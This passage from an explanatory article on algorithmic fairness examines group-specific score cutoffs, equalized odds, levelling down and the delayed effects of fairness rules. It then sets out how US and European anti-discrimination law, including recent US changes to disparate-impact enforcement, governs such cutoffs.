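Other objections are that the scores the cost rule depends on can be unreliable. One is that a calibrated score can hide information, as the bank's did when it scored applicants only by neighbourhood, and moving the cutoff does not recover it. Corbett-Davies and colleagues imagine an official who wants to release every white defendant. The official uses criminal records to sort Black defendants into risks of 10%, 20% and 40%, but gives every white defendant the average risk of 20%. A common cutoff of 30% detains only the Black defendants scored at 40%, while a cutoff of 15% detains every white defendant, including those who pose little risk.

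The recorded outcome may also be biased. Suppose heavier policing inflates arrests in A, so that people there who score 0.5 really have a 30% risk, while the scores in B are accurate. A court with a cutoff of 1/3 would then detain 300 people in A whose risk is too low to justify it. If officials knew the size of the inflation, and it was the same for everyone in A with a given score, they could correct it with a higher cutoff for A, much as Pfohl and colleagues correct for miscalibration. But officials cannot tell from arrest records how many arrests result from heavier policing. If police also watch some neighbourhoods in A more closely than others, the scores will rank people in A in the wrong order, and no cutoff can correct the ranking. Pfohl and colleagues recommend finding out how the error arises and testing the model against an outcome less likely to share it, as Obermeyer and colleagues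 did when they compared patients' illnesses instead of their costs.

Raising the cutoff for everybody to correct a biased outcome protects the people whose scores are too high, but it also changes decisions about people whose scores are accurate. In this example, a cutoff of 0.7 would spare the 300 people in A. It would also release 150 people in B who have a 50% risk, which the court had judged high enough to detain them.

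## Setting different cutoffs for different groups

A court that thinks the scores in group A overstate risk could raise the cutoff for A alone. In the running example, a cutoff of 0.7 for A and 0.5 for B gives false positive rates of 19.1% for A and 16.2% for B, and false negative rates of 41.5% and 40.6%. With a single cutoff of 0.5, the groups' false positive rates differ by 35 percentage points and their false negative rates by 27.

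But with different cutoffs, precision becomes 77.5% in A and 63.3% in B, so a flag is no longer equally likely to be correct in both groups. Two people who each have a 50% chance of the outcome now get different decisions, a flag in B and none in A. If a miss is twice as bad as a false alarm, the weighted total of errors rises from 750 to 900. If they were equally bad, the total would be 550 with either rule, because someone who scores 0.5 would add the same amount whether flagged or not.

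### Error rates that both groups can reach

Hardt and colleagues showed how to choose group-specific cutoffs that achieve equalized odds with the lowest expected loss. Their method sets the cutoffs using a sample of past cases with each person's score, group and outcome. It then needs only each new person's score and group, and it does not change the model.

The deployer first plots each group's recall against its false positive rate at every possible cutoff, which gives the group's receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. A group can also reach points between those its cutoffs give, or below its curve, if the deployer makes some decisions at random. For example, tossing a coin for each person to choose between cutoffs of 0.5 and 0.7 gives rates halfway between those of the two cutoffs. Both groups can therefore reach any point that lies under both curves. In the running example, B's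 curve is above A's until the false positive rate reaches about 63%, so A's curve sets the limit up to that rate.

The next step is to find the cheapest of these shared points. The two groups together have 1,150 people without the outcome and 850 with it, so if a miss is twice as bad as a false alarm,

total cost = 1,150 × false positive rate + 2 × 850 × (1 − recall).

For group A, this figure is 926 at a cutoff of 0.7, falls to 812 at 0.5, and rises again at lower cutoffs. The way to equalise the rates that keeps it lowest is therefore to leave A's cutoff at 0.5 and give B the same false positive rate (51.1%) and recall (86.8%). No single cutoff gives B these rates, but the deployer could reach them by flagging everyone in B who scores 0.5 or more, plus a random 92% of those who score 0.3 and 12% of those who score 0.1.

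| Rule | False positive rate, A and B | False negative rate, A and B | Precision, A and B | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 for both | 51.1% and 16.2% | 13.2% and 40.6% | 65.7% and 63.3% | 750 |
| 0.7 for A, 0.5 for B | 19.1% and 16.2% | 41.5% and 40.6% | 77.5% and 63.3% | 900 |
| 0.5 for A, 0.3 for B | 51.1% and 47.1% | 13.2% and 12.5% | 65.7% and 46.7% | 780 |
| Exactly equal rates, with lottery | 51.1% and 51.1% | 13.2% and 13.2% | 65.7% and 44.4% | 812 |

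Cutoffs of 0.5 for A and 0.3 for B bring the groups' rates within four points of each other without a lottery, and the weighted error total is only 30 higher than with the single cutoff. That is a good trade-off for a care programme. A court using them would jail 210 more harmless people in B, and it would probably not count a miss as the worse error. If it counted a false alarm as twice as bad as a miss, the same search would give a false positive rate of 3.2% and recall of 25.5% in both groups. The weighted error total would be 707, compared with 675 for a single cutoff of 0.7.

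Equal opportunity is easier to achieve because only recall has to match across groups. If the scores are fine-grained enough, one cutoff per group can equalize recall without randomness.

Hardt and colleagues compared the rules on 301,536 American credit scores from 2003, with race as the group. They assumed a lender that breaks even at scores where 82% of people avoid serious arrears. A single cutoff for everyone kept 99.3% of the profit the lender could make with the most profitable cutoff for each race. Equal opportunity kept 92.8%, equalized odds 80.2% and demographic parity 69.8%. Equalized odds reduces profit more than equal opportunity because the lender has to predict as poorly for everyone as it does for the group its scores fit worst. The order of these figures is more informative than their size, because the study counted arrears on any account a person held, and at the score where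 18% of people fall behind on some account, only about 2% default on a new loan.

### When group cutoffs are the best possible rule

A deployer might expect a more sophisticated method to beat a pair of cutoffs. Zeng, Dobriban and Cheng (2022), in *Bayes-Optimal Classifiers Under Group Fairness*, proved that under certain conditions none can. For two groups and a limit on the gap between their selection rates, the most accurate rule uses these cutoffs:

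1/2 + t/(2p₁) for the group with the higher selection rate, and 1/2 − t/(2p₀) for the other,

where p₁ and p₀ are the groups' shares of the population and t is just large enough to bring the gap within the limit. The smaller group's cutoff moves further because fewer people feel the change. In the running example, the groups are the same size, so the cutoffs move equally far, to 0.7 for A and 0.3 for B. Flagging a third of the people in B who score 0.3 then gives both groups a selection rate of 40%, and the number of errors rises from 550 to 590.

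Zeng and colleagues extend the result to equal recall and to equal false positive rates. For equalized odds, Hardt and colleagues show that the best rule also uses a separate cutoff for each group, randomised where necessary.

The proofs mainly assume that the score is the true probability of the outcome given everything the deployer knows about the person, and that the deployer may use group membership when it decides. No real score is exactly the true probability, but Hardt and colleagues proved that a score close to it gives a rule close to the best one. The guarantee is weaker for a developer who can only use a simple type of model. In 2017, Woodworth and colleagues constructed cases in which building fairness into the training of such a model works better than adjusting its cutoffs afterwards.

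### When the deployer may not use group membership

A lender may not know an applicant's race, or the law may stop it from using race. *A Unified Post-Processing Framework for Group Fairness in Classification* (Xian and Zhao, 2024) shows that the best rule then adjusts each decision based on the estimated probability that the person belongs to each group. For equal selection rates, the rule averages the group cutoffs, weighted by those probabilities. If the cutoff is 0.7 for someone certain to be in group A and 0.3 for someone certain to be in group B, a person with an estimated 80% chance of being in A gets a cutoff of 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.62.

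Adjusting cutoffs by estimated group membership misses some of the people the adjustment is meant for. A member of B whose address and work history resemble those of people in A faces a cutoff near 0.7, while a member of A whose records resemble those of people in B gets the lower cutoff. The rates are equal only if the membership estimates are calibrated, both overall and within finer sets of people, and building those estimates requires records of people's groups. A rule that cannot use membership is never more accurate than the best rule that can, because a deployer who has the information can ignore it.

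### Tests against other methods

Hundreds of papers have claimed to improve on group cutoffs, mostly by changing the training data or the training process. *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness* (Cruz and Hardt, 2023) tested these claims on 11,000 models trained on six datasets, mainly American census records, to predict things such as income and insurance coverage. The main tests compared four racial groups, and a second set compared only the two largest.

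Cruz and Hardt thought earlier comparisons had been unfair in two ways. Researchers had required exactly equal error rates from group cutoffs but accepted approximately equal ones from the newer methods, and the methods had started from models of different quality. To deal with the second problem, Cruz and Hardt undid each method's fairness adjustment by giving every model whichever group cutoffs made it most accurate, which showed how good its scores were. They then took the most accurate model on each dataset and applied group cutoffs to it with different tolerances for unequal error rates.

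On every dataset, that one model matched or beat all the others at every level of equality, within the margin of error. In three of the five main census tasks, the most accurate model had been trained with a fairness method, so those methods can produce better scores. But they lost at least as much accuracy in equalising errors as setting different cutoffs did, and one of them took about ten times as long to train as an ordinary model. Hardt was testing a method he had helped to invent, but the code and results are public. All the datasets were tables of facts about people, for which ordinary models are probably close to the best possible, so the result may not hold for images or text.

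Group cutoffs can lower accuracy substantially even when they equalize error rates with less loss of accuracy than any other method. Tomar (2025), in *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?*, used similar census data and measured results for each combination of race and sex. Cutoffs aimed at equalized odds narrowed the gap in error rates between these combinations by 8.7 points, but lowered accuracy by 13.3 points, both for the whole population and for the worst-off combination.

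Much of that loss arises because the software chose cutoffs to maximise balanced accuracy, whereas the ordinary model maximised plain accuracy. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy for people with the outcome and the accuracy for people without it. On that measure, the loss was 5.7 points for the population, about two-fifths of the original figure, and 3.2 points for the worst-off combination, about a quarter of the original figure.

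*When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, published in September 2026, reports eight tests of group cutoffs, ranging from criminal justice to farm loans, each pairing a dataset with two or three models. Group cutoffs for demographic parity narrowed the gap between groups' selection rates in 9 of the 14 pairs where it started above 20 percentage points. They widened the gap in three of the four pairs where it started below 5 points.

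Four of the five failures in the first set came from the way the test measured the gap, and they disappear if the comparison leaves out groups with fewer than 30 people in the test data. In the fifth, the model had almost memorised its training data, so cutoffs chosen on that data did not suit new people. The gap grew from 23.5 points to 36.3 with those cutoffs, but fell to 0.7 when the cutoffs were chosen on data the model had not seen.

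There is only weak evidence that group cutoffs do harm where gaps are small. Of the three gaps that widened, one grew from 1.8 points to 1.9, and the other two came from a single dataset of farm loans grouped by type of business. It still seems sensible to measure the gap before trying to correct it, and to choose cutoffs on fresh data.

### Are equal error rates a requirement of fairness?

None of these experiments shows that a deployer ought to equalise error rates. In *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness* (2020), Deborah Hellman, a law professor at the University of Virginia, argues that error rates matter. Whether a score is equally accurate for each group bears on what a deployer should believe about people, she argues, whereas fairness usually concerns how the deployer treats them. In her view, a difference between groups in the ratio of false positives to false negatives is not unfair in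 itself, but it is a reason to suspect unfairness.

With a single cutoff of 0.5, the running example has 3.4 false positives for every miss in A and 0.8 in B. Someone who saw only these ratios might well suspect that the deployer cares less about harmless people in A. But Hellman's measure differs from equalized odds. Cutoffs of 0.7 for A and 0.5 for B nearly equalise the error rates but leave 0.4 false positives per miss in A and 0.8 in B.

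The philosopher Robert Long argues in *Fairness in Machine Learning* (2021) that equal false positive rates are morally irrelevant. The earlier case of the 500 extra arrests in A supports his view, because A's false positive rate halved even though the court treated nobody better.

Brian Hedden, also a philosopher, makes a more general argument in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* (2021). He imagines people in two rooms, where each person holds a coin marked with its true chance of landing heads. A model predicts heads or tails from the marking. It cannot be unfair to either room, yet if the rooms hold different mixtures of coins, it fails almost every statistical criterion of fairness, including equal error rates, and meets only calibration within each group. Groups A and B in the running example could be two such rooms.

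Hedden's case depends on the markings being true. A real score is an estimate from partial and sometimes biased records, and a deployer usually can't tell from the statistics whether it resembles a true marking. Hardt and colleagues show this with two imaginary lenders. One adjusts applicants' scores by race, while the other uses only income, which differs between races. The scores, groups and outcomes can be statistically identical for both lenders, so no test based on them can tell the lenders apart. Hardt and colleagues therefore treat unequal error rates as a reason to investigate, not as proof of unfairness, which is close to Hellman's position.

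"Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning" also makes an argument about incentives that does not depend on what fairness is. When a lender predicts poorly for a small group, a single cutoff leaves that group's reliable borrowers without loans, and the lender has little reason to improve. Equal opportunity makes the lender bear the cost of its own uncertainty, which it can reduce by collecting better data. This argument is persuasive for lending but weaker for detention, where worse decisions may harm victims of crime. It also does not help when the gap comes from different base rates and no available data would improve the scores.

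Hedden and Long seem right that unequal error rates can arise without any unfairness. Hellman's weaker claim is consistent with that, and it supports looking for the cause of a gap in error rates before changing any cutoffs.

### Levelling down

A deployer can equalise error rates by making results worse for one group without improving them for anybody else. Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell called this levelling down in a 2023 article. Suppose the care programme in the running example has cutoffs of 0.5 for A and 0.3 for B. To make the error rates exactly equal, the programme would have to take places from 24 people in B with a 30% chance of needing care and give places to 49 people in B with a 10% chance. Nobody in A would gain.

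The same thing happens with real data. Tomar found that accuracy fell by similar amounts across combinations of race and sex, and the losses were no more concentrated in one combination than chance would produce. In the September 2026 study, a model of loan defaults flagged the poorest quarter of borrowers 2.8 times as often as the richest quarter. Group cutoffs made the rates almost equal, but the share of borrowers flagged rose in every quarter from under 4% to about 40%, although only 20% of borrowers defaulted. Some of that rise came from the switch to balanced accuracy. An auditor who checked only the ratio of the flagging rates would still have judged the group cutoffs a success.

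One option is to accept a small gap between groups. In an example from Cruz and Hardt, exact equality forces every group but one below the accuracy it could otherwise have, whereas a tolerance of five points lets each group stay on its own ROC curve. Another option, named after the philosopher John Rawls, is to seek the best result for the worst-off group rather than equality between groups. Valdrighi and colleagues prove that giving more weight to this aim never lowers any group's acceptance rate. That works for lending, where a bank can make more loans, but a programme with a fixed number of places cannot admit more people from one group without admitting fewer from another.

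### Decisions by lottery

Small, Sokol and colleagues (2024), in *Equalised Odds Is Not Equal Individual Odds*, object to the random decisions that exact equalized odds usually requires. When they applied equalized odds to credit scores, white applicants with scores of 25 and 49.5 both had a 50% chance of a loan, although the first was 6.6 times as likely to default. An applicant with a score of 24.5 had no chance, despite being about as risky as the one at 25. Some Black applicants had a 97.2% chance, which no white applicant had, and no Black applicant had a 50% chance.

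In *Bias Mitigation Post-Processing for Individual and Group Fairness*, Lohia, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2018) measured how often the decision about a person would change if only their recorded race, sex or age changed. They found that equalized-odds corrections sometimes made such changes more common.

To remedy this, Small and colleagues replace the fixed odds with a smooth curve, so that the chance of a loan rises steadily with the score while the groups' error rates stay equal. Lohia and colleagues instead change decisions only for people in the disadvantaged group who would probably have got a better result if the model had recorded them as members of the other group. In all six tests, this reduced the share of people whose result depended on their recorded group. Because the method aims for similar selection rates, it is not a way to achieve equalized odds.

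Smoother odds are less arbitrary, but a person's loan still depends partly on chance, and that chance depends on race. A lender can avoid most of the problem by accepting a small gap in error rates, as with the cutoffs of 0.5 and 0.3 in the running example. When there are too few places for everyone with the same score, a lottery among them is much easier to defend than one in which a riskier applicant can beat a safer one.

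### Small groups

Estimating a cutoff for a group takes enough people with known outcomes, and some groups have very few. The COMPAS test data in the September 2026 study included seven Asian defendants and one Native American defendant. One model's gap in error rates was 100 points, the largest possible, with these defendants included and 30 points without them. Leaving out tiny groups makes the measurement more stable, but then nobody checks how the system treats the people in them. If a group's sample contains only one kind of outcome, Tomar's software instead merges the group into a larger one, which gives its members a cutoff based mostly on other people.

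A rule can also narrow the gap by race or by sex while making things worse for a combination of the two, such as Black women. In Tomar's study, this happened in 94% of the cases where group cutoffs had narrowed a gap by race or sex. But rerunning the ordinary model with different random choices produced the same pattern 55% of the time. Among the 256 cases where group cutoffs kept accuracy within a point of the ordinary model's, the pattern appeared 62% of the time, which is not reliably different from 55%. The worst-off combination did change more often than chance would explain, in 73% of flagged cases compared with 58% between reruns. An auditor therefore needs to know how much results vary between reruns before blaming the cutoffs for harming a small group.

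### Effects over time

A person whose loan comes from a lower cutoff then has to repay it. Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, asked whether fairness rules leave a disadvantaged group better off afterwards, measured by its average credit score. In their model, repaying a loan raises a borrower's score, defaulting lowers it, and being refused leaves it unchanged. The average change for a group is

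Σ (share of the group at score x) × (chance of a loan at x) × (expected change in score at x).

The main simulation of Valdrighi and colleagues adds 75 points to a borrower's credit score for repayment and subtracts 150 for default, so a loan raises the score on average if the chance of repayment is above 150/225, or two-thirds. The table shows the average change in credit score across everyone in B, assuming that the scores in the running example are chances of repaying, that the lender earns 1 on each repaid loan, and that A is so much larger than B that the lender leaves A's cutoff alone.

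| Lender's loss on a default | Lender's cutoff for profit | Profit only | Equal selection rates | Equal recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.83 | +2.6 | +3.4 | +3.0 |
| 2.2 | 0.69 | +3.4 | −10.5 | −2.0 |

The cautious lender refuses people in B who have a 70% chance of repaying, and either fairness rule gets them loans. The other lender already lends to everyone in B who would benefit on average from a loan, so the same rules lead it to lend to people who will probably default.

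Liu and colleagues prove more generally that either rule can raise a group's average score, leave it unchanged or lower it, and that neither rule is always better than the other. Maximizing profit alone never lowers the average, as long as the lender needs a higher chance of repayment to break even than the borrower does. Requiring equal recall can give a disadvantaged group fewer loans than maximizing profit would, if that group's recall was already higher than the other group's.

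The case for fairness rules is stronger if the lender underestimates how often a group repays. If the people in B who score 0.5 actually repay 70% of the time, lending to them raises their scores. Liu and colleagues also suggest choosing the cutoff that most improves the disadvantaged group's scores within a limit on lost profit. To do this, the lender would need a good estimate of how a loan changes a borrower's score.

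In a simulation of 500,000 applicants drawn from credit data for white and Black Americans, Valdrighi and colleagues found that a fairer policy can also end up better for the lender. The most profitable cutoff for Black applicants was about 655. When a repaid loan raised a score by 37.5 points, for every policy with a cutoff for Black applicants between about 620 and 655, some policy with a lower cutoff did at least as well for both the lender and the worst-off group, and better for one of them. The lower end of that range fell to about 580 with a gain of 75 points and about 550 with a gain of 150. The cutoff for white applicants stayed the same.

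Those results come from aiming to help the worst-off group. When the goal was instead to close the gap in acceptance rates, the simulated lender also raised the cutoff for white applicants, from about 600 to 700. Under that goal, its later losses were lowest when it gave fairness no weight, so levelling down hurt the lender as well as the white applicants it refused.

The simulation assumes that an applicant loses 50 points when refused a loan, though Liu and colleagues say the real effect is small compared with that of a default. This assumption makes lending look better for applicants than it probably is. *Enforcing Delayed-Impact Fairness Guarantees* (2022) proposes a training method that does not need to assume such figures. It learns from records of what happened to people after an earlier model's decisions, so only a lender that had kept track of its applicants could use it.

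## What the law allows and requires

Since 1991, Title VII, the main US federal law against job discrimination, has barred employers from adjusting scores on employment tests, or using "different cutoff scores", on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. If the groups in the running example were races or sexes and a flag meant a job offer, an employer could not use cutoffs of 0.5 for A and 0.3 for B, even if those cutoffs brought the groups' error rates close together.

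Congress banned adjusting employment test scores by race in 1991, in response to a government practice. In the 1980s, the US Employment Service used an aptitude test to refer job seekers to employers, and many of its offices reported each person's score as a percentile within that person's racial group. An employer that interviewed everyone above the 60th percentile was therefore applying a different raw cutoff to each group and interviewing the same share of each. A National Academy of Sciences committee defended the adjustment in 1989 because the test predicted job performance only modestly, and minority applicants who would have done the job well were more likely to fail it than equally capable white applicants. Equal opportunity is meant to close this gap in recall, and the ban removed the most direct way of doing so.

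Courts have allowed some different standards for men and women in tests of strength and speed. The FBI required 30 push-ups from male trainees and 14 from women, and a man who managed 29 sued. In 2016 a federal appeals court held that the two standards were lawful if they placed an equal burden on men and women.

### Changing a cutoff after seeing who passed

In 2003 New Haven, Connecticut, gave firefighters promotion exams with a pass mark of 70%. On the lieutenants' exam, 25 of 43 white candidates passed (58%), compared with 6 of 19 Black candidates (32%) and 3 of 15 Hispanic candidates (20%). The ten highest scorers, the only people eligible for the eight vacancies, were all white. The city threw out the results because it feared a lawsuit for disparate impact, the legal term for when a neutral rule disadvantages one group more than others.

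In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court held that New Haven discriminated when it discarded the test results because of race. An employer may do so only with a "strong basis in evidence" that it would otherwise lose a disparate-impact case, and New Haven had no such basis. The Court added that the city would have broken the 1991 ban if, after seeing the results, it had adopted banding, which treats close scores as ties, to make minority scores look higher. But the Court left employers free to consider, before giving a test, how to design it so that people of every race have a fair opportunity.

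An employer that uses past applicants' records to choose a single cutoff for next year faces less legal risk than one that changes the cutoff for people who have already applied. The distinction is less clear for a screening tool that runs all year, because each month's results are also the data for choosing the next month's cutoff.

The Justice Department now takes a stricter view. *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (June 2026), an opinion its Office of Legal Counsel wrote for the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), argued that even race-neutral actions are intentional discrimination if their purpose is to change the racial balance. On that view, an employer that lowered its cutoff for everyone in order to hire more Black applicants could be discriminating against white applicants. The office relied partly on a dissenting opinion, and *Ricci* did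 not go that far.

Later that month the EEOC withdrew its 1979 guidelines on voluntary affirmative action. Since 6 July, employers have been unable to defend themselves by showing they relied on those guidelines in good faith, according to Venable's *EEOC Rescinds Affirmative Action Guidelines* (2026).

### Lending, public services and Europe

American lenders may not use race or sex to score applicants either, so a separate cutoff for Black borrowers, like the one in the simulations of delayed effects, would be illegal in ordinary lending. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act makes an exception for special purpose credit programmes, which serve groups that lenders would otherwise neglect. In April 2026 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) prohibited or restricted targeting these programmes by race, sex or religion, according to Steptoe's *CFPB Finalizes Rule Narrowing Fair Lending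 Regulations*. The consumer advocacy group NCLC argues in *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* (2026) that the rule practically eliminates such programmes at for-profit lenders.

The Constitution is the main limit on how American public services set cutoffs. A court or county that set cutoffs by race would have to show that doing so was necessary for a compelling purpose. The Office of Legal Counsel accepts only one such purpose for race-based cutoffs, which is remedying "specific, identified instances of past discrimination". The test for sex is less strict, and the federal prison system openly uses separate cutoffs for men and women.

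European law permits positive action, but usually not a lower standard for one group. In *Abrahamsson* (2000), the EU's Court of Justice rejected a Swedish rule that gave university posts to adequately qualified women over better qualified men unless the difference in qualifications was very large. The Court had earlier allowed employers to prefer women among equally qualified candidates, as long as they considered each man's circumstances and did not apply the preference automatically. In *Test-Achats* (2011), it stopped insurers from setting premiums by sex, even where sex predicts claims.

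Britain's Equality Act 2010 has a similar rule for recruitment. An employer may prefer a candidate from a disadvantaged group only if that candidate is as qualified as the alternative and the preference is proportionate. Cheshire Police tried to meet the first condition with a low cutoff. The force treated all 127 applicants who had passed its interviews as equally qualified, then favoured those from under-represented groups. In 2019 an employment tribunal ruled that the applicants were not equally qualified and that the force had discriminated against Matthew Furlong, a white man who had done well at interview.

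Outside recruitment, the British act is more flexible and lets a service provider take proportionate steps to meet a group's different needs or overcome its disadvantages. A provider might be able to use a lower cutoff to offer an underserved group places on a care programme, but it would need evidence that a less drastic step, such as outreach, was not enough. This exception exists to help disadvantaged groups, so it would be a poor basis for a stricter cutoff that imposes a burden.

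### Arguments over the ban

A ban on group-specific cutoffs protects people who would otherwise miss out on a job or loan that someone with the same score received. It is also easy to enforce, because the existence of two cutoffs shows that the deployer broke the rule. If the law allowed separate cutoffs for good reasons, a court would need data on outcomes to judge each reason.

The ban also protects minorities. Native American men reoffended 12.5 percentage points more often than white men with the same PATTERN score, so a prison system allowed to set cutoffs by race could cite accuracy as a reason to deny early release to more Native American men. Lenders could make the same argument about any group whose members default more often at a given score.

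The main argument against the ban is that a common cutoff treats people equally only if the score means the same thing for everyone. Suppose a hiring test scores everyone in B 0.2 too low, so that people in B who score 0.3 are as likely to succeed as people in A who score 0.5. An employer with a cutoff of 0.5 rejects these people in B and hires those in A. A cutoff of 0.3 for B would correct the mistake, as would adding 0.2 to B's scores, but the 1991 law forbids both. The employer can only replace the test, rebuild it or move the cutoff for everyone.

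Lowering the common cutoff can be a less accurate substitute for the direct method. In the original example, moving the cutoff from 0.5 to 0.3 raises group B's recall from 59.4% to 87.5%, but it also flags 200 more people in group A, 140 of whom do not have the outcome. Banning the direct method therefore does not stop deployers from pursuing the same goal, but it can make them do so less accurately.

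The ban on separate cutoffs for different groups seems well justified when scores are equally accurate across groups, because a lower cutoff for one group takes places from people with better prospects. It is hard to defend when a deployer can show that the same score predicts different outcomes for different groups. An exception for that case would make hiring fairer to people whom a test underrates, but it would also permit stricter cutoffs for groups whom a test overrates. Legislators might reasonably reject the exception where the underlying records are as unreliable as arrest records.

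### Justifying one cutoff for everyone

Applying the same cutoff to everyone can also be illegal. In *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), a power company required a high school diploma or a passing score on intelligence tests. According to Justia's summary, these requirements did not measure the ability to do any particular job, and they disproportionately excluded Black workers. The Supreme Court held that Title VII prohibits such barriers even if the employer did not intend to discriminate.

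A disparate-impact case now has three steps. The worker must first show that a particular practice causes the disparity. The employer must then show that the practice is related to the job and "consistent with business necessity". If the employer succeeds, the worker can still win by showing that the employer refused an equally effective alternative with less impact.

In 1978 the EEOC and three other agencies adopted the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures to help employers follow the law. Under the Guidelines' four-fifths rule, agencies generally treat a group's selection rate below 80% of the highest group's rate as evidence of disparate impact. The rule does not measure error rates, and its result can change with the cutoff.

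| Cutoff | Selection rate, A | Selection rate, B | B's rate as a share of A's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 90% | 60% | 67% |
| 0.5 | 70% | 30% | 43% |
| 0.7 | 40% | 15% | 38% |
| 0.9 | 15% | 5% | 33% |

The example fails the rule at every cutoff except 0.1, which selects everyone. But if being flagged were a burden, the rule would compare the shares of people not flagged, and those shares would get closer as the cutoff rose. At a cutoff of 0.9, they are 85% for A and 95% for B, a ratio of 89%, even though A's false positive rate is more than four times B's.

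An employer cannot make up for an unfair cutoff at a later stage of selection. Connecticut used a written test to choose supervisors, and 54% of Black candidates passed, compared with 80% of white candidates. The state had set the pass mark at 65, apparently to reduce that gap. It then promoted about 23% of the Black candidates and 13.5% of the white ones, according to the appeals court opinion on Justia. The Supreme Court held in *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982) that the balanced result was no defence against claims by people who had failed the test. A company that uses a model to choose which applicants to interview must be able to justify the model's cutoff separately.

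The Guidelines also cover cutoff scores, which should normally match the level of skill that employers expect of acceptable workers. A higher cutoff may be appropriate if the employer ranks applicants and those below it would have little chance of a job anyway, but the employer should then consider the disparate impact.

*Lanning v. SEPTA* (1999) applied a stricter version of this idea. SEPTA, Philadelphia's transit authority, required applicants for its police force to run 1.5 miles in 12 minutes. About 12% of women passed, compared with almost 60% of men. The appeals court held that a cutoff with a disparate impact must measure the minimum qualifications for doing the job successfully. Some serving officers who did their jobs well had failed the run. The court rejected SEPTA's argument that more fitness always makes a better officer.

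Critics argue that the ruling prevents employers from testing for the best candidates instead of merely adequate ones. The Federalist Society's *The U.S. Department of Education and Two Court Decisions Probe the Limits* calls the minimum-qualifications standard "novel" and "extrastatutory". The standard is hard to reconcile with ranking candidates by score, as most hiring software does. But employers can still defend a ranking as job-related, and the court was concerned with a requirement that excluded 88% of women.

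SEPTA won when the case returned to the appeals court in 2002. People who passed the run met SEPTA's standards for police tasks 70% to 90% of the time, compared with 5% to 20% for those who failed. This evidence shows that the run predicted performance, but it is weaker support for the 12-minute cutoff, because the averages include very fast and very slow runners. The disputed applicants were those who would have passed at 12 and a half or 13 minutes.

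EU law can also require employers to justify a cutoff that is the same for everyone. Greece admitted only people at least 1.70 metres tall to its police academy. In *Kalliri* (2017), the Court of Justice ruled that this was indirect discrimination against women unless Greece could show that the rule was appropriate and necessary. The Court doubted that it was, since many police tasks do not require height or strength and the state could test fitness directly. By comparison, Greece's armed forces accepted women from 1.60 metres.

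### The American retreat

President Trump's Executive Order 14281, issued in April 2025, aimed to end disparate-impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible" (Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability*, 2026). The EEOC then stopped investigating complaints based on disparate impact. Kalpana Kotagal, its only commissioner appointed by a Democrat, objected that employers increasingly use AI tools that can contain "inherent biases" (Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact*). In December 2025 the Justice Department removed disparate-impact rules from its regulations under Title VI, which covers organisations that receive federal money.

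The Office of Legal Counsel's opinion would make a common cutoff much easier to defend. It presumes that aptitude tests and similar requirements are related to the job, so an employer would only have to show that a requirement is a rational way to serve a valid purpose. SEPTA's claim that fitter officers are better would probably meet that standard. A worker who proposes a lower cutoff would have to prove that it works "just as well", including on cost. The office also complains that the Guidelines list between 19 and 34 "essential" items for documenting a test's validity, depending on the method. That is a heavy burden for a small firm, but it is a reason to shorten the list, not to presume that every test works.

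Charlotte Burrows, a former EEOC chair, defends the older approach in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* (2026). She argues that the civil rights test of whether a screening device measures what the job requires applies to software that scores CVs as well as to written exams. Her case seems strongest for automated tools, whose users often cannot explain a rejection. Presuming that such a tool is job-related removes the main legal reason to check whether it is.

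The opinion does not have the force of law, so workers can still sue under Title VII, whose text only Congress can change. The Guidelines' status is less clear. On 24 June 2026, two weeks after the opinion that they were unlawful, the White House's regulatory office renewed approval for their record-keeping requirements until June 2029 (DirectEmployers (2026)). The government's personnel agency removed them from federal hiring rules, effective 31 July, but still requires job-related procedures (OPM (2026)). The EEOC had announced plans to rescind its own copy, which applies to private employers (National Law Review, *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026)). The latest known step was sending the proposal to the White House for review (Law360, *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*). Private employers were therefore probably still subject to the Guidelines in early December 2026.

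The retreat from disparate impact has gone further in lending. The CFPB's April rule, in effect since 21 July, removed every reference to disparate impact from the regulation that implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. It is unclear whether courts will accept the agency's reading of that law, according to Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026). The Federal Trade Commission has also given up disparate-impact cases (Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases*).

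The ban on using different cutoffs for different groups is still fully in force, but federal agencies have mostly stopped asking employers and lenders to justify a single cutoff for everyone. A cautious American company therefore has more reason than before to leave a cutoff alone, even if it produces a large gap between groups. State laws may partly offset this. Since January 2026, for example, Illinois has prohibited employers from using AI in ways that have a discriminatory effect.

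### New York City's audit at the median

New York City requires an independent audit before an employer uses an automated tool to screen candidates for a job or promotion. Employers must publish the results, but the law sets no minimum result that a tool must meet. If the tool selects people or sorts them into classes, the auditor compares the groups' selection rates. If it gives scores, the auditor finds the share of each group that scores above the whole sample's median, then divides each share by the highest group's share to get the group's impact ratio.

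In the running example, the median of all 2,000 scores is 0.4, and 70% of A and 30% of B score above it, so B's impact ratio is 0.43. An employer could publish that figure whether it interviewed only people who scored 0.9, which would make the actual ratio 0.33, or everyone who scored at least 0.3, which would make it 0.67.

A tool can have a perfect impact ratio and still select one group at less than half the rate of another. Suppose two groups' scores follow bell curves with the same centre, but one group's standard deviation is 0.8 times the other's. Half of each group scores above the median, so the impact ratio is 1. If the employer sets the cutoff 1.5 of the wider group's standard deviations above the centre, it selects 6.7% of that group and 3.0% of the other, a ratio of 0.45.

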